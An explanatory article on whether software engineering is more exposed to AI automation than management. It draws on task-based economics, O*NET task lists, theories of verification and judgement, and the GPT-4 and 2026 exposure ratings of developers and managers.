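# Is software engineering more exposed to AI automation than management? What task-level evidence shows

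## What is being compared, and what "exposed" means

Labour economists define a job's exposure to AI as the extent to which AI could speed up or perform its tasks. Software engineers, meaning the developers and programmers who design, write, test and review code, often work towards a stated goal and can check their code with tests. Managers, from team managers to chief executives, set goals, allocate money and staff, and answer for the results. They often decide on incomplete information and wait a long time to learn whether they decided well. For these reasons, many people expect software engineering to be far more exposed than management, and expect AI to automate it first.

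The best-known people who say this build AI or write code. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, said in January 2026 that AI could do "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do within six to twelve months, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Coding Profession Could Disappear Within a Year*. Boris Cherny created Anthropic's Claude Code, a coding agent that writes, runs and revises code with little supervision. Munis (2026), in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*, quoted his forecast that the title of software engineer "is going to start to go away" by the end of the year. Cherny said Claude had written all of his code for months, though he still checked it. Sawicki (2026), a working programmer, argues much the same in *6 Reasons Why Programming Is Especially Exposed to AI Automation*. The researcher Andrej Karpathy gave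 the usual reason in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, which is that AI learns best where it can make many attempts and have each one scored automatically.

Cherny's remarks also make the contrast with management less clear. He predicted that everyone would become a product manager, which implies that deciding what to build will outlast writing the code. But he also expected AI to spread to nearly any work done on a computer. He already uses Cowork, Anthropic's version of the tool for people who don't code, for the managerial chore of messaging colleagues who haven't updated a shared spreadsheet.

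The expectation contains three separate claims, and it is quite possible to accept one and reject another:

- The capability claim: AI can do more of a developer's tasks than of a manager's.
- The usage claim: AI is already doing more of a developer's tasks than of a manager's.
- The jobs claim: developers lose more jobs to AI than managers do.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, describe software engineering as the profession where AI's abilities are most advanced and adoption has been exceptionally fast. But they reject the idea that AI causes mass layoffs once its abilities pass some threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that by May 2026 Amodei was talking less about jobs disappearing and more about jobs changing and multiplying.

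All three claims are comparative, but much of the evidence doesn't compare the two jobs. An experiment in which developers finish sooner with an AI tool is informative about developers, but without similar results for managers, it can't show which job AI affects more.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

Most economists who study automation start from the task model, in which a job is a bundle of tasks and technology acts on the tasks. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) is the standard reference. As *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) explains, a firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever costs less. One task can't replace another, so a car with a welded chassis still needs brakes. As AI improves or gets cheaper, firms give it more of the tasks.

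Whether a firm automates a task depends on the cost of checking the machine's work as well as on the machine's ability. Suppose a developer costs $60 an hour and needs two hours to fix a bug, so the fix costs $120. If a coding agent produces a fix for $10 and the developer spends half an hour checking it, the total is $40, and the firm gives the task to the agent. If checking takes two hours, the total is $130, and the developer keeps the task even if the agent's fix is good.

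Automating a task can affect a job in several ways. Workers stop doing that task, which economists call the displacement effect. The product also gets cheaper, and if customers respond by buying much more of it, firms may need more people for the remaining tasks. New tasks can also appear that people do better than machines, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. Amodei made the demand argument in the remarks Fortune reported, calling it the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that efficiency gains can expand demand.

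He paired it with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the slowest part of a system limits the speed of the whole. If writing code takes 40% of a developer's week and AI cuts that time to zero, the other 60% still takes as long as before, so the developer can get through at most about 1.7 times as much work (1/0.6).

The effect of automation on pay depends on which tasks remain. *Whose job is safe from AI?* (Harford, 2025) retells an example from the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both used to spend much of their time on routine work, such as spotting discrepancies and doing arithmetic. After computers took over that work, wages rose for accounting clerks and fell for inventory clerks. Autor and Thompson explain the difference by the expertise the remaining work requires. If a machine takes the easy tasks, the remaining job demands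 more expertise, fewer people qualify for it, and pay rises. If a machine takes the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining job and pay falls, though employment may grow. It is hard to tell which case applies to software, because writing code could be the routine part of a developer's job or the expertise that kept other people out of it.

Firms can also split a job, at some cost, by giving the exposed tasks to AI and the rest to someone else. Garicano, Li and Wu's *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* argues that AI's effect on an occupation depends on how costly this split is, because labour markets price jobs, not tasks. Princeton's notes on the argument give three reasons tasks are hard to separate: actions need to be synchronised, knowledge from one task helps with another, and an employer can only measure some outcomes jointly. Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy* puts store managers in a middle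 tier, where AI can do the thinking part of the job but not the social and physical parts, and senior managers in the most protected tier, where the value of the work depends on authority and trust.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, object that analyses of this kind assume the occupation survives while machines take over its tasks one by one. An AI agent can take a goal and deliver a finished product, including the coordination between steps. In their hypothetical case, agents close a company's monthly accounts at 80% of a human bookkeeper's quality, and one person catches the remaining errors across fifty agents. The firm then has a strong reason to abolish the bookkeeper's post rather than keep the bookkeeper on for the other 20% of the work. This is a good objection to adding up exposed tasks and assuming a person will always do the rest, but a weaker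 one to the bundle view, which already allows for jobs whose tasks can be separated at little cost. Gupta and Kumar also leave software and management occupations out of their calculations, so their scores can't settle the comparison here.

### O*NET and its task lists

To count exposed tasks, researchers need a list of tasks. Nearly all of them use O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes occupations through the tasks workers perform and through surveys of how they work. Version 30.2 has 923 occupations and 18,796 pairings of an occupation with a task, by the count of Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*

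The entry for Software Developers on O*NET OnLine, the database's public website, has 17 tasks. Five of them, some shortened:

- "Modify existing software to correct errors"
- "Prepare reports or correspondence concerning project specifications, activities, or status"
- "Determine system performance standards"
- "Analyze user needs and software requirements to determine feasibility of design"
- "Supervise the work of programmers"

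The entry for General and Operations Managers on O*NET OnLine also has 17, among them:

- "Prepare staff work schedules and assign specific duties"
- "Review financial statements, sales or activity reports"
- "Set prices or credit terms for goods or services"
- "Establish or implement departmental policies, goals, objectives, or procedures"
- "Recommend locations for new facilities"

Software engineering and management both include well-specified and judgement-heavy tasks. A well-specified task has a stated goal and a quick, easy test of whether the worker has met it. Correcting an error in a program is well-specified. So, largely, is preparing a staff schedule, where every shift needs enough people and nobody can work two at once. A task is judgement-heavy if its goal is unsettled or nobody can check the result quickly or easily. Examples include judging whether a software design is feasible,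 setting a department's goals, and choosing a site for a new facility, which may take years to prove right or wrong.

Only three of the 17 tasks on the developers' list mention programming or designing, developing or modifying software, and none consists only of writing code. Most of the others involve conferring with colleagues and customers, reporting, planning, training users or supervising staff. The managers' list includes stocking shelves and greeting customers, because the occupation covers store managers and plant superintendents as well as operations directors. O*NET lists chief executives and managers of computing departments separately, so a result for "managers" depends on which occupation a researcher looked up.

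The surveys behind O*NET support the idea that managers have more discretion than software developers. Among general and operations managers, 86% reported "a lot of freedom" to make decisions, and 72% said their decisions have very important results for co-workers or the company. Among software developers, 46% reported "some freedom". These answers describe the job as a whole, so they don't show how much of a manager's week goes to open-ended decisions and how much to schedules and reports.

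O*NET also separates Software Developers from Computer Programmers, who work from specifications drawn up by developers or others. The tasks in O*NET OnLine's *Computer Programmers* are much closer to the popular picture of coding, such as writing and rewriting programs, correcting errors and conducting trial runs. In 2024 the United States had 1,693,800 software developers and 121,200 computer programmers, a ratio of about fourteen to one. The government projects that from 2024 to 2034 the number of developers will grow much faster than average and the number of programmers will decline. Results on AI also differ between the two occupations, so a headline that programmers are the most exposed workers in the economy may describe the smaller occupation and should not be applied to everyone who builds software.

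### Exposure, adoption and displacement

Mouchel and colleagues count a task as exposed if access to a current AI system could cut the time it takes by at least half, at equal quality. They take this definition from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Eloundou and colleagues. Most research on exposure uses some version of this definition.

The definition doesn't specify who does the work afterwards. If AI halves the time a task takes, a person may still do the rest. Exposure therefore covers both automation, in which AI carries out the task itself, and augmentation, in which AI helps a person do it. The equal-quality condition is also easier to apply to fixing a bug than to setting a department's goals, because a rater needs some idea of what a good result looks like.

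Theoretical exposure is a rating, by people or models, of whether AI could speed up a task. Observed exposure is based on records of what people actually use AI for. It is closer to adoption, the actual use of AI for a task at work, but it misses use of products that the records don't cover.

In the jobs claim, displacement means a fall in employment or hiring because AI does the work. This is narrower than the economists' "displacement effect", which covers tasks that workers stop doing, whether or not anyone loses a job. Exposure doesn't establish displacement, because several decisions come in between. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) lists them as whether a firm adopts the technology, whether it gives a particular task to AI, and whether a worker loses a job as a result. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the usual exposure measures capture only whether automating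 a task is feasible. Cost, law, ethics and social acceptance determine how likely automation is and how soon it comes.

Preparing staff schedules, a common management task, illustrates the differences between exposure, adoption, augmentation, automation and displacement. The task is exposed if AI could draw up an equally good schedule in half the time. A chain of shops adopts AI for the task when its managers start using it to draft schedules. That use is augmentation while managers correct the drafts and decide who works when, and automation once the software publishes the schedule without them. Displacement happens only if the chain then employs fewer managers than it otherwise would have. If the managers spend the saved hours on the shop floor instead, the task has been automated without any job losses.

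### Two study designs

One common design in research on how AI affects work and jobs is the randomised trial, in which researchers assign people at random to work with or without an AI tool. The two groups then differ only by chance and by the tool. If one group finishes faster or does better work by more than chance would explain, the tool caused the difference, at least for those people, those tasks and that version of the tool.

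A difference-in-differences comparison takes the change in an outcome for a group more affected by AI and subtracts the change for a less affected group. If hiring fell by 8% in exposed jobs and by 3% elsewhere, the estimated effect is a fall of five percentage points. The estimate is right only if the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups without AI. A rise in interest rates that hit software firms harder than other employers would violate that assumption.

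## Why coding might be automated before management, and why it might not

Economists and AI researchers offer four main theories of which work machines take over first. The theory based on how easily people can check results gives the clearest reason to expect AI to automate software engineering before management. The other three either treat the two jobs alike or make the order depend on how capable AI becomes and on who decides what the work is for.

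### Routine and non-routine work

For decades, economists explained automation by asking whether anyone could write down the rules for a task. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, as with record-keeping and calculation, and non-routine if nobody understood its rules well enough to program them. They borrowed the idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Non-routine tasks can be easy and very common. Most adults can drive through city traffic or read a scrawled cheque, but they can't spell out how.

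In their model, firms combine routine and non-routine work. Computers can replace workers in routine tasks, so when the price of computers falls, pay for routine work falls with it. Firms then use much more routine work, nearly all of it done by computers, which makes each hour of non-routine work more valuable. The formula is Q = (L + C)^(1−β) × N^β, where Q is output, L is routine labour, C is computers, N is non-routine labour and β is the weight of non-routine work. If β is one half and the total routine input grows fourfold, an extra hour of non-routine work becomes worth twice as much.

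Autor and colleagues listed "managing others" among the non-routine tasks that computers strongly complement. Their definition of non-routine tasks also covers programming, which they didn't list, because it includes "generalized problem-solving". They quoted the management writer Peter Drucker, who predicted in 1954 that new technology would require many managers to plan and many trained workers to design and maintain the tools. Their theory therefore implied that computers would help both managers and programmers. American data fitted the theory well. Between 1970 and 1998, employment moved away from jobs heavy in routine mental work and towards those heavy in analysis and in directing and planning. The shifts were largest in the industries that adopted computers fastest.

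So the best-known theory of computerisation gives no reason to expect AI to automate software engineering before management. It held that computers could do only tasks that people could spell out in explicit instructions, and Autor and colleagues said this limit applied "at present". In a footnote, they set aside neural networks, which learn patterns from data, because these had played little part in the computer revolution up to then.

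Modern AI uses neural networks, which learn a task by adjusting their internal numbers until their outputs fit examples, so nobody has to state the rules. Ide and Talamàs (2023) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* that this lets AI acquire tacit knowledge, which people pick up from experience and can't write down. A human expert can apply such knowledge only for the hours one person can work, while a firm can run as many copies of an AI system as its computers allow. Learning from examples therefore weakened the barrier that had protected both programmers and managers. An explanation of why software engineering might still be automated first has to identify some other difference between the two jobs.

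### Specifying and checking the work

One such difference is in the second stage of AI training. Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, describes the first stage as imitation, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of mostly human-written text. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model tries to solve set problems, and training strengthens whatever led to successful attempts.

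Reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt, and code can be scored automatically in several ways. A compiler, the program that translates code into a form a computer can run, rejects malformed code almost at once. Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the right answers. In a post that Willison reproduced, Karpathy says the model must also be able to start again each time and make many attempts. A coding exercise meets all three conditions. A company that buys a competitor can't undo the purchase and try again, makes few such purchases, and has no automatic score for any of them.

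In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei generalizes the point into a rule that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable, which are applied below to one developer task and two manager tasks from the O*NET lists.

| Property | Correct an error in a program | Prepare a staff schedule | Recommend a site for a new facility |
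|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good result is | Usually | Mostly, though staff may dispute what is fair | Often not |
| A check takes seconds | Yes, if someone has written tests | Yes, for gaps and double bookings | No, it can take years |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes | No |
| The check tracks quality closely | As closely as the tests do | Fairly closely | Poorly, since much else affects the site's results |
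| Results can be ranked | Partly, by tests passed | Yes, for example by unfilled shifts | Only by forecast |

Checking also matters once people use the system. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, points out that an unreliable AI answer is acceptable if checking it is far easier than producing it. Suppose an AI system gets a task right one time in four, so a correct result takes four attempts on average, and each attempt costs $2. If a reliable check costs $1, a correct result costs $12 on average. If the check takes an expert an hour and costs $100, a correct result costs $408, and the firm may as well have the expert do the work.

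*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the cost of checking work. The cost rises with the checker's wage and with the time it takes for the true result to appear, and falls with the checker's experience. The wait is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. Waiting adds to the cost even when nobody is working, because someone remains answerable for any undiscovered mistake. An experienced investor can often foresee how a deal will turn out, which shortens the wait, but experienced people also charge more.

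These arguments explain why AI might learn to fix bugs before it learns to choose sites, but they don't show that managers are safe from automation. Catalini and colleagues expect many tasks to fall into a "Runaway Risk Zone", where AI can do the work cheaply but checking it costs too much. A firm that automates such a task saves on salaries straight away, while the losses from bad decisions appear much later or fall on someone else. Slow feedback would then make managerial decisions hard to automate well, but it wouldn't stop firms from automating them.

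The argument also has a weakness on the software side. Tests check only what somebody thought to test, and writing them requires first deciding what the program should do. Wei's example is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but which a layperson can quickly see is working. The layperson can't see whether it stores passwords safely, or whether it was worth building. Wei also concedes that following someone else's data-processing code and confirming that it works can take as long as writing it. He suggests preparing tests in advance, which makes later checks quicker, but for a new product, writing those tests involves much of the work of deciding what to build.

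Karpathy seems to accept this. Dubach writes in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that Karpathy said in 2026 that knowing what to build and why was becoming the bottleneck, the slow part that Amdahl's law describes. Dubach adds that Karpathy thinks everything can be automated eventually, in an order that depends mainly on how easy the work is to check. *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, a blog post by the investor Wing VC, quotes Amodei making a similar distinction. He is confident that AI will do coding from end to end and less sure about tasks nobody can verify.

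The checking argument is the best of the four for expecting coding to be automated before management, but it is about tasks, and it extends to whole jobs only if developers spend more of their time than managers do on work that is easy to check. That is likely for developers who mostly write code to a specification, but much less clear for senior engineers who spend the week on design, review and talking to customers.

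### Prediction and judgement

If the scarce part of the work is deciding what to aim for, better AI could make the people who decide more valuable. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) treats AI as a low-cost way to make predictions, which it defines as using known information to generate new information. A decision also requires judgement, which here means working out how good or bad each possible outcome would be. For example, a bank looking at a suspicious card payment needs a prediction of whether it is fraud. Unless that prediction is certain, the bank also needs judgement to work out how much it would lose by refusing an honest customer and how much by paying a thief.

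Their basic model has a safe choice and a risky one. For example, suppose a company can keep its current product, which will earn $100,000, or launch a new one that will earn either $180,000 or nothing. Next year's customers are equally likely to be mostly businesses or mostly households. Prediction means learning which they will be, and judgement means working out what the launch would earn with each kind of customer. Until someone works that out, $180,000 and nothing are equally likely for each kind.

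- Without judgement, the launch is worth $90,000 on average whoever the customers are. The company keeps the current product and earns $100,000, and even a perfect prediction wouldn't change its choice.
- With judgement but no prediction, the company launches only if the new product would succeed with both kinds of customer, which has a one in four chance. It earns $120,000 on average (0.25 × 180,000 + 0.75 × 100,000).
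- With both, the company launches whenever the product suits the customers it is going to have, which happens half the time. It earns $140,000 on average.

Judgement is therefore worth $20,000 to the company without prediction and $40,000 with it. If working out the payoffs costs $30,000 in staff time, the company will do this only once it has good predictions. If it costs $50,000, the company will never do it, and the predictions will stay worthless. So Agrawal and colleagues conclude that prediction and judgement are complements as long as judgement isn't too difficult.

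In this theory, the people who exercise judgement benefit, and they aren't always managers. Developers exercise it when they decide whether a faster program is worth a higher risk of errors. Judgement can also move from one job to another. In radiology, for example, if a machine estimates the chance that a mass is malignant, someone still has to weigh a biopsy against doing nothing. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether that will be a radiologist, a doctor later in the patient's care or someone in a new job that merges several specialities. In the same way, judgement about a product could pass from managers to the developers who build it, or from developers to managers who direct coding agents themselves.

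This whole argument depends on the assumption that only people can exercise judgement. Agrawal and colleagues defended it in 2019, arguing that AI could not infer what people value, except in simple experiments in closed settings. Catalini and colleagues, replying to later work by Agrawal and colleagues, argue that AI agents are increasingly able to do so. Experts help by recording how they make decisions, which turns their experience into training data for their replacements, a problem Catalini and colleagues call the "Codifier's Curse". Even if AI doesn't learn to judge, a firm may need a person to make a given judgement only once. After the bank has decided what each kind of mistake costs, software can approve or refuse every later payment.

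The objection is strong for decisions that a firm makes thousands of times and whose results it records, such as granting credit or setting prices. It is weaker for decisions made every few years, because there are few past cases to learn from and many factors affected each outcome. Catalini and colleagues expect high-dimensional tasks, such as business strategy and engineering breakthroughs, to need private data that public knowledge can't replace. The same reasoning therefore applies to the hardest work in software.

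They also think checking will stay scarce after judgement no longer is. A person who can recognise good work from one AI agent can't check the work of a hundred agents running at once. Supervising the agents could occupy managers, senior developers, or both.

### Workers, managers and exceptions

The economist Luis Garicano proposed in 2000 that firms have hierarchies because knowledge is scarce and hard to pass on. In his theory, workers deal with ordinary problems and pass the ones they can't handle to more knowledgeable "solvers." Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

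Ide and Talamàs add AI to this theory. Each person has a knowledge level z between 0 and 1, the share of problems that person can solve alone. A worker passes every unsolved problem to a solver, and each request takes a fraction h of the solver's time. A solver therefore supports n workers, where h × n × (1 − z) = 1. If h is one half and the workers can solve 60% of their problems, one solver supports five of them. If they can solve 80%, one solver supports ten.

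An AI agent in the model is equivalent to a person with a fixed level of knowledge, and firms can run a great many of them. In the main example, h is one half and people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes roughly the bottom three quarters workers and the rest solvers. The first case is an AI that can solve 42.5% of problems, so it enters as a worker:

1. Firms get a cheap supply of routine work, and the pay of people who did that work comes under pressure. By the model's wage formulas, someone exactly as knowledgeable as the AI loses about a quarter of their pay.
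2. The most knowledgeable solvers stop helping people and start supervising AI agents. Each supports about three and a half agents, where the very best previously supported about eight people. They still earn more, because the agents are so cheap.
3. With so many AI workers to support, firms need more solvers, and they promote the best of the human workers.
4. The people who remain workers now get help from less knowledgeable solvers, so they produce less than before.

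The second case is an AI that can solve 85% of problems, which is as good as many of the human solvers:

1. The least knowledgeable workers take their exceptions to the AI instead of to a person. They solve more problems and earn more.
2. Firms need fewer human solvers of middling ability, and these people go back to routine work.
3. The solvers who remain are the most knowledgeable, and each supports a larger team. The top people gain again, since AI agents also do routine work for them.

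The model ranks people by knowledge within a firm, so it suggests that AI will affect junior staff in both jobs before senior staff in either. A senior engineer who helps junior colleagues with hard bugs is a solver, and a new manager who handles ordinary cases and refers the rest upwards is a worker. The model therefore doesn't quite support the prediction that AI will affect developers first and managers later, as it improves, which treats developers as workers and managers as solvers. It also leaves out most of what distinguishes managers, who set goals, settle disputes and answer for results as well as solving problems their staff can't.

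The effects of AI depend on its form as well as its knowledge. Ide and Talamàs distinguish autonomous AI, which can do the work itself, from AI that only advises. Their example of AI that only advises is GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant; a coding agent is closer to autonomous AI. AI that only advises doesn't compete with workers for routine work, so the least knowledgeable people gain the most from it, but it can compete with solvers to give advice. Autonomous AI leads to more total output and benefits the most knowledgeable people most. A firm that gives its junior developers a good assistant may therefore have less need for the team leader who used to answer their questions, even though the assistant replaces no developers.

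Nobody in the main model becomes unemployed, because Ide and Talamàs assume that there is always more work available than people and AI agents can do. They also find that if computing power outgrows the supply of work, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI loses their job, and the remaining workers handle the problems it can't solve. In this theory, whether AI causes unemployment therefore depends on how much work is available, not just on the hierarchy.

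### The part of management that is neither ambiguous nor strategic

Managers spend much of their time writing reports, scheduling staff, and checking whether work is on time and within budget, so all four theories look less favourable to them than they would if managers spent their time on strategy and hard exceptions. A schedule has nearly as clear a test as a bug fix. A monthly report mostly restates figures the company already has, so someone can check it in minutes. Neither task calls for much judgement in Agrawal and colleagues' sense, because the company has already decided what it wants from each.

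The routine-task theory allowed for this from the start. Autor and colleagues noted that computers can take over the routine parts of mostly non-routine work, and that a machine can replace much of what a person does without copying all of it. Cash machines, for example, took over many of bank tellers' functions, though they couldn't verify a signature or make polite conversation.

Managerial tasks have not always stayed with managers either. Autor and colleagues compared two editions of a US government careers handbook. The 1976 edition described secretaries who relieved their employers of routine duties, chiefly typing, shorthand and dealing with callers. According to the 2000 edition, office automation and restructuring had led secretaries to take on responsibilities "once reserved for managerial and professional staff", such as training new employees and doing research online.

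Suppose a company has four team managers who each spend half the week on reports, schedules and progress checks, and AI takes over all of that work. The decisions that remain amount to two people's work, so the company could give two managers twice as many teams each, even if AI made no strategic decisions.

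## Exposure scores: rating the tasks of each job

Researchers usually estimate an occupation's exposure to AI by rating how much AI could speed up each task O*NET lists for it, then combining the ratings into one score. In the most widely used scores, which run from 0 to 1, software developers get 0.87 and general and operations managers get 0.47. These ratings support the claim that AI can do more of a developer's tasks than of a manager's. But the size of the gap depends heavily on how much weight researchers give to tasks that AI could speed up only with extra software, and on whether they count tasks or hours.

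### Abilities, patents and tasks

Researchers were scoring occupations long before ChatGPT. Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues cite Carl Frey and Michael Osborne in *Across the Atlantic*. Frey and Osborne estimated each occupation's risk of computerisation from the work it required. Michael Webb compared the text of AI patents with descriptions of tasks, so a job scored highly if its tasks resembled what inventors were patenting. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans linked progress in AI to the abilities each occupation needs.

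Exposure scores based on abilities tend to put managers near the top. The OECD policy brief *AI and Employment* reports that AI has made significant progress in information ordering, memorisation, perceptual speed and deductive reasoning. It lists managers among the most exposed occupations, along with business, legal, and science and engineering professionals. This is plausible, but engineers and managers both need deductive reasoning, so a score based on abilities has trouble distinguishing an engineer working out why a program crashes from a manager working out why a team keeps missing its deadlines.

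Another approach is to choose a list of activities that AI is good at and measure how much each job involves them. The Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* (2025) describes such an index by Erik Vasilauskas and Mike Horrigan, who used O*NET surveys to measure the importance and intensity of 16 such activities in each occupation. The most exposed jobs were again white-collar ones, such as analysts, engineers and professional service providers. The results depend on which 16 activities are chosen, and they give little evidence of whether AI could do a particular task in a particular job.

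### The halving test

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, rated the tasks themselves. For each task, they asked whether a large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, could halve the time at equal quality. People and GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, sorted the tasks into three main classes:

- **E0, no exposure:** the model can't halve the time.
- **E1, direct exposure:** the model can halve the time on its own, through a chat window.
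- **E2, exposure with extra software:** the model alone isn't enough, but software built on top of it could halve the time. An example is a tool that searches a company's internal sales records.

Some versions add a class E3 for tasks that need the AI to understand images, and treat it like E2 in the calculations.

The occupation's score, called β, is the average over its tasks. An E1 task counts as 1, an E0 task as 0, and an E2 task as δ, a weight between 0 and 1 that is usually set at 0.5:

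β = (number of E1 tasks + δ × number of E2 tasks) ÷ number of tasks

Suppose two of a job's ten tasks are E1, six are E2 and two are E0. Its score is 0.2 if δ is 0, 0.5 if δ is 0.5, and 0.8 if δ is 1. Bagnoli and colleagues treat the scores at δ = 0 and δ = 1 as lower and upper bounds on exposure.

The usual weight of 0.5 is a convention. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can determine the right weight, because it expresses how much credit to give now for software that companies haven't built yet. The choice can change the results substantially. The 2024 journal version of *GPTs are GPTs* estimated that language models with simple interfaces could affect more than half the tasks in about 1.8% of jobs. Including current and likely future software built around the models raised that share to just over 46%.

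Jobs with the same β can differ in how many of their tasks AI can speed up, so β is not the share of a job's tasks that AI can do. A job made up entirely of E2 tasks scores 0.5, and so does a job in which half the tasks are E1 and half are E0. AI might speed up every task in the first job, but only after a lot of integration work. It can already speed up half the tasks in the second job and may never help with the rest.

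### Where developers and managers score

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used these ratings to study unemployment and published β scores for 923 occupations, weighting every task equally. Computer programmers score 0.941, the eighth highest. Software developers score 0.868, general and operations managers 0.471, and chief executives 0.452.

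No management occupation scores close to software developers. Management scores range from 0.286 for biofuels production managers to 0.583 for purchasing managers. Managers of software work score like other managers, with 0.529 for managers of computing departments and 0.571 for IT project managers. Computer and mathematical occupations average 0.741, the highest of 22 groups, while management averages 0.463 and ranks seventh. Managers are therefore moderately exposed in the 2023 ratings, slightly more than teachers and far more than construction workers (0.069).

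Because each task counts as 0, 0.5 or 1, a score narrows down the labels that could have produced it. Software developers have 19 tasks in these data, and their score of 0.868 means the tasks add up to 16.5 points, which requires at least 14 E1 tasks. The 17 tasks of general and operations managers add up to 8 points, which could come from 16 E2 tasks and one E0 task, eight E1 tasks and nine E0 tasks, or various mixtures in between. The table shows what each occupation's score could be at the two extremes of δ.

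| Occupation | Tasks | Score at δ = 0.5 | Possible scores at δ = 0 | Possible scores at δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Programmers | 17 | 0.94 | 0.88 to 0.94 | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Software Developers | 19 | 0.87 | 0.74 to 0.84 | 0.89 to 1.00 |
| General and Operations Managers | 17 | 0.47 | 0 to 0.47 | 0.47 to 0.94 |
| Chief Executives | 31 | 0.45 | 0 to 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.90 |

The managers' real mixture is probably heavy on E2, because GPT-4 put far more tasks in that class than in E1. According to Mouchel and colleagues, it put 41.4% of all tasks in the classes that need extra software or image understanding, and only 13.5% in E1. If so, the gap between the two jobs exists largely because a chatbot could speed up more of the developers' tasks on its own, while more of the managers' tasks would require connecting it to the company's data. Someone who counts tasks that need such software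 as fully exposed could conclude that managers are nearly as exposed as developers.

Most of the tasks O*NET currently lists for software developers aren't about code. The list behind the 2023 ratings had 19 tasks and was probably similar. So many of the 14 or more tasks rated E1 were probably ones that managers do too, such as analysing requirements, reporting and conferring with colleagues. GPT-4 may have rated ordinary office work as more exposed when the job title was software developer. Either way, the developers' high score isn't mainly due to code being easy to check.

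### Ratings for the AI systems of 2026

The 2023 ratings imagined a chatbot. Mouchel and colleagues rated every pairing of an O*NET occupation and task again in 2026, this time for an AI agent that can browse the web, fill in forms, edit documents and spreadsheets, and manage email and calendars with the worker's permission. It has no special connection to the company's internal systems, so tasks that need one are still E2. They used seven AI models with openly published weights, in four steps:

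1. A search program looked for relevant passages in a collection of about 53,500 news articles and research abstracts, and kept up to five per task.
2. Each model received the passages, the task, and six facts about the occupation from O*NET surveys, such as how often its workers talk face to face.
3. The model split the task into two to five parts, rated each part, and gave the whole task the rating of the part that takes up most of the time.
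4. The researchers averaged the seven models' scores for each task, then averaged over the tasks in each occupation, giving more weight to tasks that workers do more often.

A second version, the calibrated index, gives more weight to the models whose ratings best match records of what people use Claude for.

Step 3 matters a lot for managers. AI can speed up the research and drafting involved in negotiating a labour agreement, but the new ratings put this task in E0 for compensation and benefits managers. GPT-4 had put it in E2. Construction managers' site inspections moved the same way. One of the models rated monitoring customer preferences, a task of sales managers, E2 because the data are in the company's own systems. The same model rated correcting and modifying software E1 because most of the time goes into coding.

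Managers' ratings are low mainly because of meetings and access, and hardly at all because their decisions are hard, contrary to the usual argument that ambiguity protects them. The instructions to the models put "breaking down ambiguous problems" and comparing options in E1. The tasks they exclude from E1 are mostly those that require someone to be present, sign off in person, or access restricted data. Including ambiguous problems in E1 may overstate what AI can do, because it is hard to judge whether open-ended work is of equal quality.

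Compared with GPT-4 in 2023, six of the seven models put more tasks in E1. The share in E2 and E3 fell from 41.4% to between 12% and 24%. In the calibrated index, about 41% of the tasks that GPT-4 had rated E2 dropped to E0, 18% rose to E1, and the other 41% stayed in between. Better AI thus made some of these tasks directly exposed, but closer attention to how workers spend their time moved more of them to E0. Average scores fell for both management and computer occupations, and rose only for the legal group and the business and financial group.

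The number of American workers in exposed occupations, meaning those that score above 0.5, still depends on δ:

| δ | 2023 ratings (millions) | 2026 ratings, simple average (millions) | 2026 ratings, calibrated (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The count at δ = 1 is more than thirteen times the count at δ = 0 with the 2023 ratings, and three and a half times with the simple average of the 2026 ratings. The cut-off makes the 2023 count especially sensitive to δ, because dozens of occupations score exactly 0.500 in the list that Frank and colleagues published. Marketing managers, for example, don't count as exposed at δ = 0.5, but they would at a slightly higher δ if their tasks are mostly E2.

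Mouchel and colleagues also tested whether the ratings match what people actually use AI for. They compared tasks for which Claude's records show use with tasks for which they don't, and measured how often the task with recorded use had the higher rating. The 2023 ratings were right about 77% of the time, and the new ones between 79% and 82%. But the 2023 ratings did well mainly by separating E0 from everything else. Among tasks that GPT-4 had rated feasible, they were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Among all the pairs they matched, Claude's records show use for roughly 19% of those rated E1 in 2023 and 15% of those rated E2.

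This weakens the comparison between developers and managers, because the gap in their scores probably comes mostly from the difference between E1 and E2. The test is also limited because it covers one company's product, people may use AI for a task without halving the time it takes, and the records leave out tasks that GPT-4 had rated E0.

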